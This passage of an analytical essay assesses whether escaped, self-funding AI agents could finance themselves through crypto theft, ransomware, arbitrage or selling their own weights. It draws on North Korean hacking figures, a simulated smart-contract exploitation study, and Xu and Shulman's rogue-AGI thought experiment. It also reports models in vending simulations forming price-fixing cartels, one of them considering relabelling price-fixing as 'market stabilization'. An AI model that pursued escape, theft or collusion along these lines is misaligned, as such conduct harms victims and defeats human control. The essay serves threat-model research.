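| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | 72% |
| First half of 2026 | $643 million | KelpDAO, $292 million | 45% |
| 2026 to the end of October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | 86% |

CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) gives Chainalysis's estimate of the 2024 total, and Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025) gives its estimate for 2025. Both 2026 totals come from TRM. The size of the Bybit theft comes from Gerut's *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (2026).

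A few large thefts account for most of the money. On October 29, 2026, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That was nearly as much as North Korea had stolen in all its other thefts since 2017. Excluding each year's largest theft, North Korea stole about $1 billion in 2024, $560 million in 2025 and $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

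Irregular income makes monthly bills hard to cover. A population of AIs that spent $1 billion a year on rented chips would owe about $83 million a month. Two thefts accounted for 90% of what North Korea stole in the first half of 2026, so a population with the same income would have needed large savings to pay for its chips in the other months.

Yearly totals for North Korea's thefts depend on which hacks investigators attribute to it, and investigators sometimes disagree. TRM attributed 39% of the value stolen in crypto hacks in 2024 to North Korea, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses*, while Chainalysis attributed 61%. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries, counts only thefts it can attribute with high confidence, and its total for 2024 is at least $1.19 billion.

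The estimates for 2025 are closer. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) counted $1.65 billion up to September. The US State Department added $400 million for the following three months, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The total of $2.05 billion is almost the same as Chainalysis's figure. However, Chainalysis contributed to the monitors' report, so this isn't independent confirmation.

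The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). President Trump was less sure and told reporters that "we don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). TRM and Chainalysis had both reached the FBI's conclusion within a day of the theft.

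### IT workers under false names

North Korea earns steadier income from its IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and send most of their pay home. Their work is much closer to what a population of freelancing agents would do. They typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

The sanctions monitors found that 1,000 to 1,500 of these workers were in China. At those rates, they would earn $42 million to $180 million a year. A panel of UN experts estimated in 2024 that the whole programme brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. The panel's higher estimate is plausible, since it includes workers in other countries and in North Korea itself.

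A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that earned $3,500 a month would keep about $3,000 after paying Moonshot for inference, six times the surplus assumed in the earlier growth example. Bringing in $2 billion a year would take between 17,000 and 48,000 such earners. That would be a small population of AIs, but more than ten times the number of fake employees the monitors counted in China.

The workers also need a lot of help from people abroad. In one set of raids and arrests across 16 American states, the Justice Department seized 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers. In another case, it announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker. A population of agents would probably need similar helpers.

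### What the money pays for

US officials and the sanctions monitors agree that the stolen money helps fund North Korea's weapons. A senior Justice Department official said so again in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). Nobody outside North Korea has published accounts that match a particular theft to a particular missile. The evidence is mostly about who runs the hackers, nearly all of whom work for bodies that the UN has sanctioned over the weapons programmes, such as the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

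There is also some evidence of direct purchases. The monitors found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which is used in ammunition. 38 North notes that income from IT workers also pays for construction and consumer goods.

The $2.02 billion stolen in 2025 is a large sum for such a poor country. It would be about 11% of North Korea's 2019 GDP, for which OCCRP gives an estimate of about $18 billion.

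### What the state provides

South Korea's intelligence service estimated North Korea's hacking workforce at about 8,400 people in 2024. Divided among all of them, the 2025 thefts come to about $240,000 each. Many of them spy rather than steal, so the amount per thief is higher.

An AI population could match those numbers with 8,400 copies of K3.1 Pro, which would cost about $18 million a year to run on rented chips. That is less than 1% of what North Korea stole in 2025, so labour clearly isn't the expensive part, though the model would be worse at stealing because Moonshot removed hacking material from its training.

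The state support behind the hackers is harder to copy. North Korea recruits talented graduates from Moranbong University, trains them and pays them whether or not they steal anything that year. It won't arrest them or hand them over. The US has charged North Korean hackers with crimes, but it can't get into the buildings where they work. By contrast, a hosting company can switch off a rogue AI agent in seconds.

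North Korea also benefits from two of its neighbours, China and Russia. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, it has laundered money through at least 15 Chinese banks and relies heavily on traders in China to exchange cryptocurrency for cash. Russia has protected it diplomatically by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The panel closed in April 2024, and 11 countries set up the Monitoring Team to replace it.

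### Stolen money and money to spend

The thieves could not spend all of the $6.36 billion they stole. Within a day of the Binance theft, stablecoin issuers and other partners had frozen close to $3 billion, according to Help Net Security. TRM put the frozen amount at nearly $2.7 billion and found that the thieves still held another $2.4 billion in currencies that have no issuer to freeze them. That leaves about $1.3 billion, some of which the thieves may already have moved on or lost in hurried sales.

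Even the $2.4 billion is hard to use. The FBI published 628 addresses linked to the theft and asked exchanges and other crypto companies to block payments from them. Anyone who takes the money risks having it frozen later. The thieves had converted most of what they took into ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and ether's price dropped nearly 6% after news of the theft.

Stolen funds sometimes go unspent. The Block reported that the proceeds of one large theft in 2026 had stayed mostly untouched after the hackers moved them to Ethereum. A government that can wait for years may not mind, but a population of AIs can't pay its current rent with coins that nobody will accept until later.

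Turning stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money also requires people. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) describes organised crime groups, human intermediaries and cash as parts of the process. Being good at theft doesn't make someone good at laundering the proceeds. In 2024, thieves who were probably North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from a blockchain game called Munchables and then struggled to move it.

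The amount that a thief can actually spend is roughly:

spendable money = stolen money × (1 − share frozen) × (1 − share lost to middlemen)

At Binance, about 42% was frozen. Bybit's chief executive said in April 2025 that about 4% had been frozen by then. If middlemen take 20% of the rest, which is an assumed round number, thefts of $2 billion would leave the hackers about $900 million at the Binance rate and about $1.5 billion at the Bybit rate.

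Freezing money is also much easier than returning it to its owner. By mid-November, the US government had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the Binance money. The first major recovery, in December, was only $28 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). Binance had meanwhile set aside more than $6.3 billion of its own funds to cover the loss, so the theft may have cost it several times what the thieves will ever spend.

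### Damage to victims and income for criminals

Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime mix these two things together. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and then made their own from surveys of victims and figures for security spending. They put the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion:

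- about $200 billion that individuals lose directly
- about $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses
- about $100 billion in additional spending on defence

Criminals receive none of the money spent on defence or on consultants who repair companies' systems. Even the direct losses overstate criminals' income, because some victims get their money back from a bank or insurer, and launderers take a cut of the rest. On these figures, a reasonable guess is that criminals take $200 billion a year, but it could easily be half or double that.

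A different method shows how uncertain this is. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If victims report only 10% of losses, and the rest of the world loses money in proportion to its GDP, the global total is about $630 billion. If victims report 90%, the total is about $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in this method.

An individual attack can cause far more damage than it earns. In May 2017, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 300,000 computers, disrupted Britain's National Health Service and stopped work at car factories. The attackers received roughly $140,000 in ransoms, which would have funded fewer copies of an agent than the income from Truth Terminal's tweets. High estimates put the damage at $10 billion, or about $70,000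 for every dollar of ransom.

If criminals take around $200 billion a year, North Korea's $2 billion in 2025 was about 1% of the total. A market that size could support a population of AI thieves, and their effect might not show up in the totals. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that an extra $1 billion in damage would increase total damage by about 0.2%, which is far too small to detect in such poor data. But anyone can see a large individual theft when it happens on a blockchain.

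### Robbing smart contracts in a simulation

The figures so far cover thefts by people. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published one of the few studies that measure both what AI agents could steal and what it would cost to run them. The study, from a research programme with Anthropic, tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The researchers ran every attack on a simulated copy of a blockchain, so nobody lost money.

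The simulated test used 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models each had up to eight attempts per contract, with up to an hour for each attempt. Together, the models found ways to rob 207 of the contracts, for a total of $550.1 million.

This total is very weak evidence of what agents could earn. Every contract in the set had a known weakness, so the agents didn't have to spend money searching safe ones. The thefts were also public, and the models could have learned about them in training. Xiao and colleagues note that they can't calculate a profit from this part of the study.

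They therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, could rob 19 of these 34 contracts, and the total fell to $4.6 million. Two contracts supplied 92% of that, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. North Korea's takings were similarly concentrated in a couple of big successes. Claude Opus 4.5 got $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from a single contract, from which GPT-5 took only $1.1 million.

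The most useful part of the study is the search for new weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues selected 2,849 contracts that had appeared on one blockchain over six months, held at least $1,000 each and had no known flaws. They had GPT-5 examine each one once:

| GPT-5's search of 2,849 new contracts | |
|---|---|
| Contracts it could rob | 2 |
| Total takings | $3,694 |
| Total cost of running the model | $3,476 |
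| Average cost per contract examined | $1.22 |
| Average takings per successful attack | $1,847 |
| Average model cost per successful attack | $1,738 |
| Average profit per successful attack | $109 |

So the whole search made $218, a return of about 6%, before any other expenses. Earning $1 billion at $109 per success would take about 9 million successes. At the same success rate, the agents would have to examine 13 billion contracts. Only 9.4 million had appeared on that blockchain in the six months, and most held little or no money.

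Running costs have fallen a lot since then. As Xiao and colleagues expected, this would make such searches more profitable, but the profit can't exceed the money the contracts hold. If inference had been free, the same search would have made $3,694 instead of $218.

Better models could find more flaws. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount models could take from the 2025 contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, starting from only $5,000. They expected that trend to slow. A few contracts with a lot of money in them also strongly affect the trend, because the amount an attack yields depends more on how much the contract holds than on how difficult the flaw is.

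Competition would also cut into the profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the same contracts and found the same two flaws. Only one of the two models could have taken the money, and everything spent on running the other would have been lost. People were searching too. A real attacker drained about $1,000 from one of the contracts four days after the agents found its flaw, and a well-meaning hacker rescued the money in the other contract and returned it to its owners.

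The simulation also favored the agents by starting each one with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which would have been worth around $1 billion at the time. An agent with $4.75 in its wallet might not be able to carry out the same attacks.

### What happened to smart contracts in 2026

Newer models are much better at exploiting smart contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which tests how well agents find, fix and exploit flaws in these contracts. The best model exploited about 72% of the flaws, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, released roughly six months earlier. But EVMbench doesn't measure profit, and it uses flaws found in earlier security reviews, so the agents were again pointed at code known to contain flaws.

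Real thefts give a better idea of how much money is available. TRM recorded 207 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, its highest count for any six months, but total losses fell to $972 million from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. More than 100 of the hacks were fairly small attacks on smart contracts. Cheap AI may have contributed to the record number of hacks, but CoinGeek reports no evidence that it did.

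About 76% of those losses came from attacks on the systems and people around the contracts. All other losses, including those from smart-contract attacks, came to about $233 million, or $467 million a year at the same rate. A population of AIs that took all of it would have less than half of the $1 billion budget. Contracts hold far more than thieves take, so better agents could steal more than this. But contract owners can use the same agents to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks.

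### Which bills $2 billion a year would cover

To come close to North Korea's income, a population of AI agents would therefore have to rob large exchanges too. The table shows what the population could buy with $2 billion a year if it could spend all of it, and with $900 million if freezes and middlemen took the rest. Each row assumes the population spends everything on one thing.

| Bill | With $2 billion | With $900 million |
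|---|---|---|
| Running copies of K3.1 Pro on rented chips for a year | 913,000 copies | 411,000 copies |
| Adding copies at $2,000 each | 1 million copies | 450,000 copies |
| Influence campaigns the size of Project Lakhta | 167 | 75 |
| A final training run like GPT-6 Astra's | The full cost, with $600 million to $900 million left | 64% to 82% of the cost |
| A frontier run with its experiments | 20% to 100% of the cost | 9% to 45% of the cost |

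Income on this scale would easily cover a large population or more influence campaigns than anyone could sensibly run. It might pay for a final training run, but probably not for the research that has to come first. North Korea's example is a reason not to read too much into the last two rows. It stole enough in 2026 to pay for several final runs, at least on paper, but it has no publicly known frontier model. Even with the money, it can't simply buy 100,000 of the best chips, because export controls stop companies from selling to it.

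An AI population would have some advantages over North Korea. Its workers cost almost nothing, and it could pay some hosts and inference providers directly in cryptocurrency, without first converting it to cash. It might also find flaws in exchanges that human hackers have missed. If it stole one-fifteenth of what the thieves took from Binance and could spend all of it, it could run nearly 200,000 copies for a year.

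But a group of AI agents would be fugitives from the moment of the theft. Reputable hosts would refuse money from addresses on the FBI's list, and less reputable ones could keep the payment without providing the service, knowing that an AI can't go to court. The brokers who serve North Korea know that it will bring them more business next year. They would have less reason to deal honestly with agents that might have vanished by then.

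A population of AI agents could solve many of these problems by working for a government willing to shelter it. North Korea would be an obvious candidate. The agents might then keep their servers and have somewhere to spend the money, but they would again have a sponsor, which would have armed guards at the data centre.

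## Arbitrage bots and ransomware gangs: what competition does to earnings

The growth formula holds only while each new copy earns as much as the first. That is unlikely when copies compete for customers with each other and with everyone else who has downloaded the same model.

### Free entry

Economists usually model this with free entry, which means that anyone who expects a profit can join the market. Suppose customers in some line of business spend M dollars a year in total, N copies share that money equally, and each copy has a running cost of C dollars a year. Then:

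surplus per copy = M/N − C

New copies keep joining until the surplus reaches zero, which happens when M/N = C, or N = M/C. If M is $1 billion and C is $10,000, the market supports 100,000 copies. That value of C is about $4,000 more than a year of inference for Kimi K3.1 Pro costs at Moonshot's prices.

| Copies | Income per copy | Surplus per copy | Combined surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $800 million |
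| 50,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500 million |
| 80,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 | $200 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

Every additional copy reduces the combined surplus by its own running cost, so someone who controlled all the copies would run as few as could do the work. Copies that decide for themselves keep multiplying, because each new one takes a full share of the market from the others.

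Losing copies stops the growth a little sooner. If 10% of copies disappear each month and a replacement costs $2,000, each copy needs a surplus of $200 a month to keep the population constant. Growth then ends at about 81,000 copies, when replacements use up each copy's entire surplus of $2,400 a year.

The population would still survive, because it could pay its running costs indefinitely. It would also have paid for many new copies along the way, but it would have no money left for an influence campaign or a training run.

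### Hanson's contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to minds that can be copied. He imagined that people could run a working model of a human brain, called an "upload", on a computer. One upload, a contract lawyer, has to decide whether to copy herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, and the copy then faces the same decision.

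Hanson argues that even a few lawyers who think this way would push the wage down to the lowest that any of them would accept. Many of the other lawyers would lose their jobs, although the total number of lawyers would rise, and a large share of those still working could be copies of one person. Lawyers wouldn't need savings to copy themselves, since a lender could pay for the hardware and the copy could repay the loan from its wages.

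Hanson later gave Gizmodo a more exact version, which amounts to:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training / number of trained copies) + extra payoff

The extra payoff is the amount needed to get two productive minds to compete for the same type of job. The middle term shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. The $42,000 course of reinforcement learning priced earlier would add $4,200 to the cost of each copy if ten copies used it, but only 42 cents if 100,000 did.

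AI agents might push wages even lower than uploads would. Hanson's lawyer can refuse work that would make a copy miserable, while a self-funding agent only has to cover its running cost. An agent with a sponsor can charge even less. Human users buy most of the tokens on iLands, for example, so agents there can sell their services below cost.

### Who gets the profit from arbitrage

Blockchain trading bots have been competing like this for years. An arbitrage bot profits from price differences. Suppose one automated exchange sells a token for $1,000 and another will buy it for $1,010. The bot can put both trades into a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does, and make $10 before fees. It needs no customers or reputation, which ought to suit an anonymous agent.

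But only the first bot gets the $10, because its trades close the gap. The Ethereum blockchain processes transactions in batches called blocks, and whoever assembles a block chooses the order. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) describes the resulting chain of payments. The people who run the bots, known as searchers, pay firms called builders for an early place in a block. The builders bid against each other to have their block accepted, and the winning bid goes to the validator whose turn it is to add the next block.

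If only one searcher spots the $10 gap, it can offer a builder a few cents. If two spot it, each would rather raise its offer than lose the trade, and the bidding can continue until nearly all of the $10 is gone. *Searcher Competition in Block Building* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result for blocks with many trades. The validator almost surely gets the full value when arbitrage is easy to find and many searchers submit similar trades, but searchers can keep most of it when few of them compete for each trade.

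Under one payment rule in the paper, each searcher receives the value the block would lose without its trades. If two searchers submit the same trade, the block loses nothing when either one leaves, so neither is paid.

It doesn't take many bots to reach that point. Suppose each bot independently has a 10% chance of spotting a given gap. With ten bots, when one spots a gap, there is about a 39% chance that no other bot has (0.9^9). With 50 bots, that chance falls to about 0.6% (0.9^49). Copies of one model would probably do worse, since they tend to notice the same things. Even two different models found the same two flaws in the search of new smart contracts.

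Real margins are thin too. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found that two big searchers, SCP and Wintermute, kept only 10% to 15% of their revenue from arbitrage between ordinary exchanges, such as Binance, and exchanges that run on a blockchain. They passed nearly 90% to builders.

That figure probably exaggerates how much they lost to competition, because both searchers work with builders in their own firms, and money that leaves the searcher may only have moved to another part of the firm. For the builder beaverbuild, though, adding the searcher's profit raised the overall margin by only about one percentage point. Another builder with its own searcher had a margin of about 27%. Both estimates are upper bounds. Titan, the builder with the highest total profit, had no searcher.

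Arbitrage was lucrative, but much of the money went to firms that controlled the order of transactions. A population of agents that only found trades would be in the weaker position.

*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) describes competition among searchers as uneven, because they specialise in different trades and some see private orders that never appear in the public queue. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the most that someone can make by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.) An anonymous agent would presumably struggle to get access to these private orders, because their senders have to trust the firm that receives them.

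### More ransomware, less money

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's network, lock or steal its files, and demand payment. New gangs form easily. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite counted 61 new groups in the year to March 2026 and 146 active groups by June.

The table compares Chainalysis's estimates of ransom payments with Black Kite's annual victim counts, which run from April to March. The two latest payment totals come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

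| Year | Ransom payments | Claimed victims, from April of that year | Payments per claimed victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.25 billion | About 4,900 | $255,000 |
| 2024 | $892 million | About 6,000 | $149,000 |
| 2025 | $820 million to $900 million | 7,551 | $109,000 to $119,000 |

The number of victims rose by about half in two years, while payments fell by roughly 30%. The last column isn't the size of a typical ransom, because gangs mainly list victims who haven't paid and sometimes recycle old cases. The direction is still fairly clear, and Chainalysis's own figures show claimed attacks rising even faster, by 50% in 2025 alone.

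There is no payment total for 2026 yet, but the number of attacks hasn't fallen. Bitdefender, another security company, counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of the year, up 6% from a year earlier, according to Inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Check Point's separate count reached a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter. In that quarter, 117 groups claimed at least one victim, 42 of them for the first time, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The ten busiest gangs claimed 49% of these victims, whereas the top ten in the first quarter had claimed 71%.

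This looks like the free-entry model, with more and more gangs dividing total revenue that doesn't grow. But victims can't choose a cheaper gang, so gangs have little reason to undercut each other. The median ransom rose in 2025 from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

Ransomware gangs don't seem to be running out of victims either. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* argues that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited because so many organisations have poor security. When the Cl0p gang used a single software flaw to steal data from more than a thousand organisations, it showed signs of struggling to handle them all.

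The share of victims who pay has changed the most. Chainalysis put it at 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Combined with the growth in attacks, those figures imply that about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, and that the average payer paid roughly a third more.

Better backups are one reason fewer victims pay. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026) dates the decline in payment to 2019 and attributes much of the gangs' change in tactics to victims who can restore their own files. Gangs responded by stealing data and threatening to publish it, which a backup can't prevent, but this works less well. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that only 15% of its clients paid in the second quarter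 of 2026 when the attackers had stolen data without locking anything.

Victims have good reason to doubt that paying will help. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names.

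Competition may well have contributed to that distrust. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* explains that large gangs invest in decryption tools that work because they need future victims to believe that paying will get their files back. A gang that plans to vanish in two months has much less reason to do so, and each failure to restore files after payment makes victims less willing to pay other gangs. Having many small competitors therefore reduces what gangs earn, though nobody seems to have separated this effect from those of backups, police action and victims simply refusing to pay.

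For a population of AIs, the total income from ransomware may matter more than the cause. In 2025, all the world's ransomware gangs together took in less than the round budget of $1 billion a year. AI agents could probably do some of the work better, such as searching stolen files for embarrassing material, and RUSI expects early gains there. But better searching doesn't help much when a victim has decided not to pay anyone.

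### GPT-3 in 2011

In an online debate in July 2026, a sceptic about self-funding AIs argued that income depends on how good a model is compared with its competitors. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could probably have made its owner a millionaire in 2011, when the best alternatives were programs that chose each word by how often it followed the previous few. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 today would lose to people with the same idea and a much better model.

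On this view, a rogue AI starts at a disadvantage because it has to bid for hosting against companies and governments that can use the best models, and it has no special knowledge to sell. The sceptic thought the same problem explains why so few people make a passive income with AI, despite the many articles promising one.

Someone replied that this was a bad bet against future models, which will be much cheaper to run and still able to break out, copy themselves and raise money. These models could also design effective malware to help them spread. The sceptic answered that even if everyone's models improve, a small one without rich backers is still competing with large ones that have them. The argument had never been that models are too slow or expensive.

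I̶n my view

The sceptic and the person replying were mostly talking about different things. The sceptic is right about income from customers, who have no reason to pay current prices for last year's quality. The reply is stronger on survival, since a copy that costs very little to run can keep running on very little income, and malware on stolen machines doesn't need customers.

The comparison with GPT-3 also leaves out price. A weaker model can win a client who needs acceptable work if it is cheap enough. Suppose one model passes 40% of jobs at $30 an attempt and another passes 20% at $10. The weaker model costs $50 per success, compared with $75 for the stronger one. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, GPT-6 Sol made 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and its inference for the simulated year cost $104, compared with $810 for Astra. K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best closed model in early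 December, so it is far less outdated than GPT-3, but it gives its user no competitive advantage because anyone else can offer the same quality at the same price.

### Why cheaper inference lowers prices too

Suppose an agent sells market reports for $12 each and spends $10 on inference for each one, making $2. If only its inference cost falls to $1, it makes $11 per report. If everyone's cost falls to $1, competitors can cut their prices. At the same 20% markup, a report would sell for $1.20 and the agent would make 20 cents, so it would have to sell ten times as many reports to make as much as it did originally.

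Price cuts by AI companies usually reach all their customers at once. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, while Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5 as half the price of Fable 5. An agent that switched to a cheaper model on the first day might have higher margins until its competitors switched too.

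In the free-entry model, cheaper inference makes a large population easier to sustain but doesn't increase its surplus. Reducing the cost per copy, C, from $10,000 to $1,000 raises the number of copies from 100,000 to 1 million and leaves the surplus at zero.

An agent gains more from savings its competitors don't share. A copy running on a stolen chip pays no rent but can still charge the market price. Cheaper inference also doesn't reduce the amount of money in a wallet that an agent could steal, but it makes searches cheaper, which attracts more thieves.

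### Price cartels in a vending simulation

Copies of one model might avoid all this by agreeing not to compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location. They could make such an agreement by email, but they often end up in price wars.

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four games between three new models, and none of the models colluded. The table compares each model's average final balance with what it made when it had the location to itself.

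| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

If the three had divided one machine's income, their balances would have fallen by about two-thirds. They fell by much less, perhaps because lower prices brought in more sales. Three sellers are also far from free entry, and four games is a small sample.

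Earlier models were more likely to fix prices. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, started every cartel in its five Arena games. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical, and later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

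Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. So models can organise a cartel without much help, but their willingness to do so varies a lot from one release to the next.

It is less clear that cartels were profitable. Fable 5 finished last in its games, behind Opus 4.8, which accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did. A seller outside a cartel can take the cartel's customers by charging slightly less. Fable 5 may have lost for other reasons too, since it did worse than Opus 4.7 when it played alone.

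Copies of the same model might trust each other more than these competitors did. If they shared a wallet, they could act as one firm and limit their own numbers without needing a cartel. Hanson expected some families of uploads to do this, deciding centrally how many copies to make so that they could control prices.

That works only if they can keep others out. If a disciplined population in the same $1 billion market stops at 20,000 copies, each has a surplus of $40,000 a year. That surplus gives anyone with an open-weight model a strong reason to enter, and another 80,000 agents would bring it back to zero. The population also has to control its own members, because a copy that breaks the rule and multiplies will soon have more descendants than the copies that obey it.

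### Rare skills and larger markets

An agent that finds something new to sell can make a lot of money before others copy it. If 100 copies earned $10 million a year from a niche they had to themselves, and each cost $10,000 a year to run, their surplus would be $9 million a year. Eleven months of that would pay for about 4,000 new copies, or about a dozen influence campaigns like the AI version of the Internet Research Agency's campaign. The profit doesn't have to last, because an influence campaign is a temporary expense.

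Hanson also argues that if a skill is expensive to learn, the first family of uploads to learn it can charge well above the cost of running a copy, much as software companies do. For AI agents, this protection looks weak wherever rivals can catch up with $42,000 of training. It would be stronger for a skill that depended on secret data or private access, such as the access the better-placed searchers have.

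Cheap labour could also create new demand. People who would never pay $200 for a translation might pay $2, so M needn't stay at $1 billion. Economists measure this with elasticity, written here as ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If it is constant, total spending changes in proportion to:

price^(1 − ε)

Suppose prices and running costs both fall by 90%, so that C drops from $10,000 to $1,000:

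| Elasticity | Market after the fall | Copies it supports | Surplus under free entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $316 million | 316,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 1 million | $0 |
| 1.5 | $3.2 billion | 3.2 million | $0 |

A larger market supports many more copies of an agent, but they still compete away the surplus. Market growth helps most while it outpaces the arrival of new copies, and growth that fast is hard to sustain when a copy takes only hours to set up.

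Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first make people more productive and raise their wages. Once computers can do most jobs, they can replace people faster than they help them, and wages can fall as quickly as the price of computers. A population of agents might likewise earn well while its work complements that of people and other software, then lose that income as more agents learn to do the whole job.

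Equipment can also run short. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* sets out the argument that if the number of workers grows much faster than the supply of equipment and other capital, each additional worker produces less. For AI agents, that equipment would include chips. At 20 copies per chip, 3.2 million copies would need 160,000 of the newest chips. If that demand pushed up chip rents, C would rise again and the market would support fewer copies. Chip owners would then collect much of the money, as builders do from arbitrage bots.

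## An escaped model that sells itself: Xu and Shulman's thought experiment

Competition lowers the price of work that many agents can do. An agent running on a model that nobody else had would face less competition, and it could also sell the model. Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that such a sale could make an escaped AI immensely rich. Mark Xu wrote the essay from interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI.

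In Xu and Shulman's example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most of the work people can. Alice escapes by uploading a copy of itself to the internet. Alpha has to pay extra to make its own copy of Alice do what the company wants, a cost known as an "alignment tax". The escaped copy doesn't have this cost. But Alpha starts with 100 to a million times as many resources, so the escaped copy would need a huge cost advantage to overtake Alpha by reinvesting its income.

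### Thirteen years or two centuries

Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They calculate that if dishonest methods let the employee grow twice as fast, catching up would take about 13 years:

ln(10,000) / ln(2) ≈ 13.3 years

This is right if the gap halves every year, which is a lot to ask. If the fund made 5% a year, the employee would have to make 110% (2 × 1.05 = 2.10). A commenter called Hoagy took "twice as fast" to mean returns of 10% instead of 5%, and got 189 years. The exact figure is slightly higher:

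ln(10,000) / ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 198 years

Hoagy added that a fund can grow much faster by attracting other people's money, as the investment company BlackRock has. That would be hard for an escaped AI, because its investors would have nobody to sue if it kept their money.

### From $1 trillion to a price

In the second half of the hedge-fund comparison, part of the fund's value comes from its secret trading strategies. An employee who knows them might carry away closer to 10% of the fund's wealth ($100 billion) than 0.01% ($100 million), and rival funds might pay for the strategies. Similarly, Alice's chief asset is its own weights, which a competitor called Beta could use to enter Alpha's market.

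Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train. They base the upper end on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if a model could earn absurdly high profits, someone would have spent less to train a weaker one six months earlier and taken some of those profits. They also assume that competition from Beta halves the total profit and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market.

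| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
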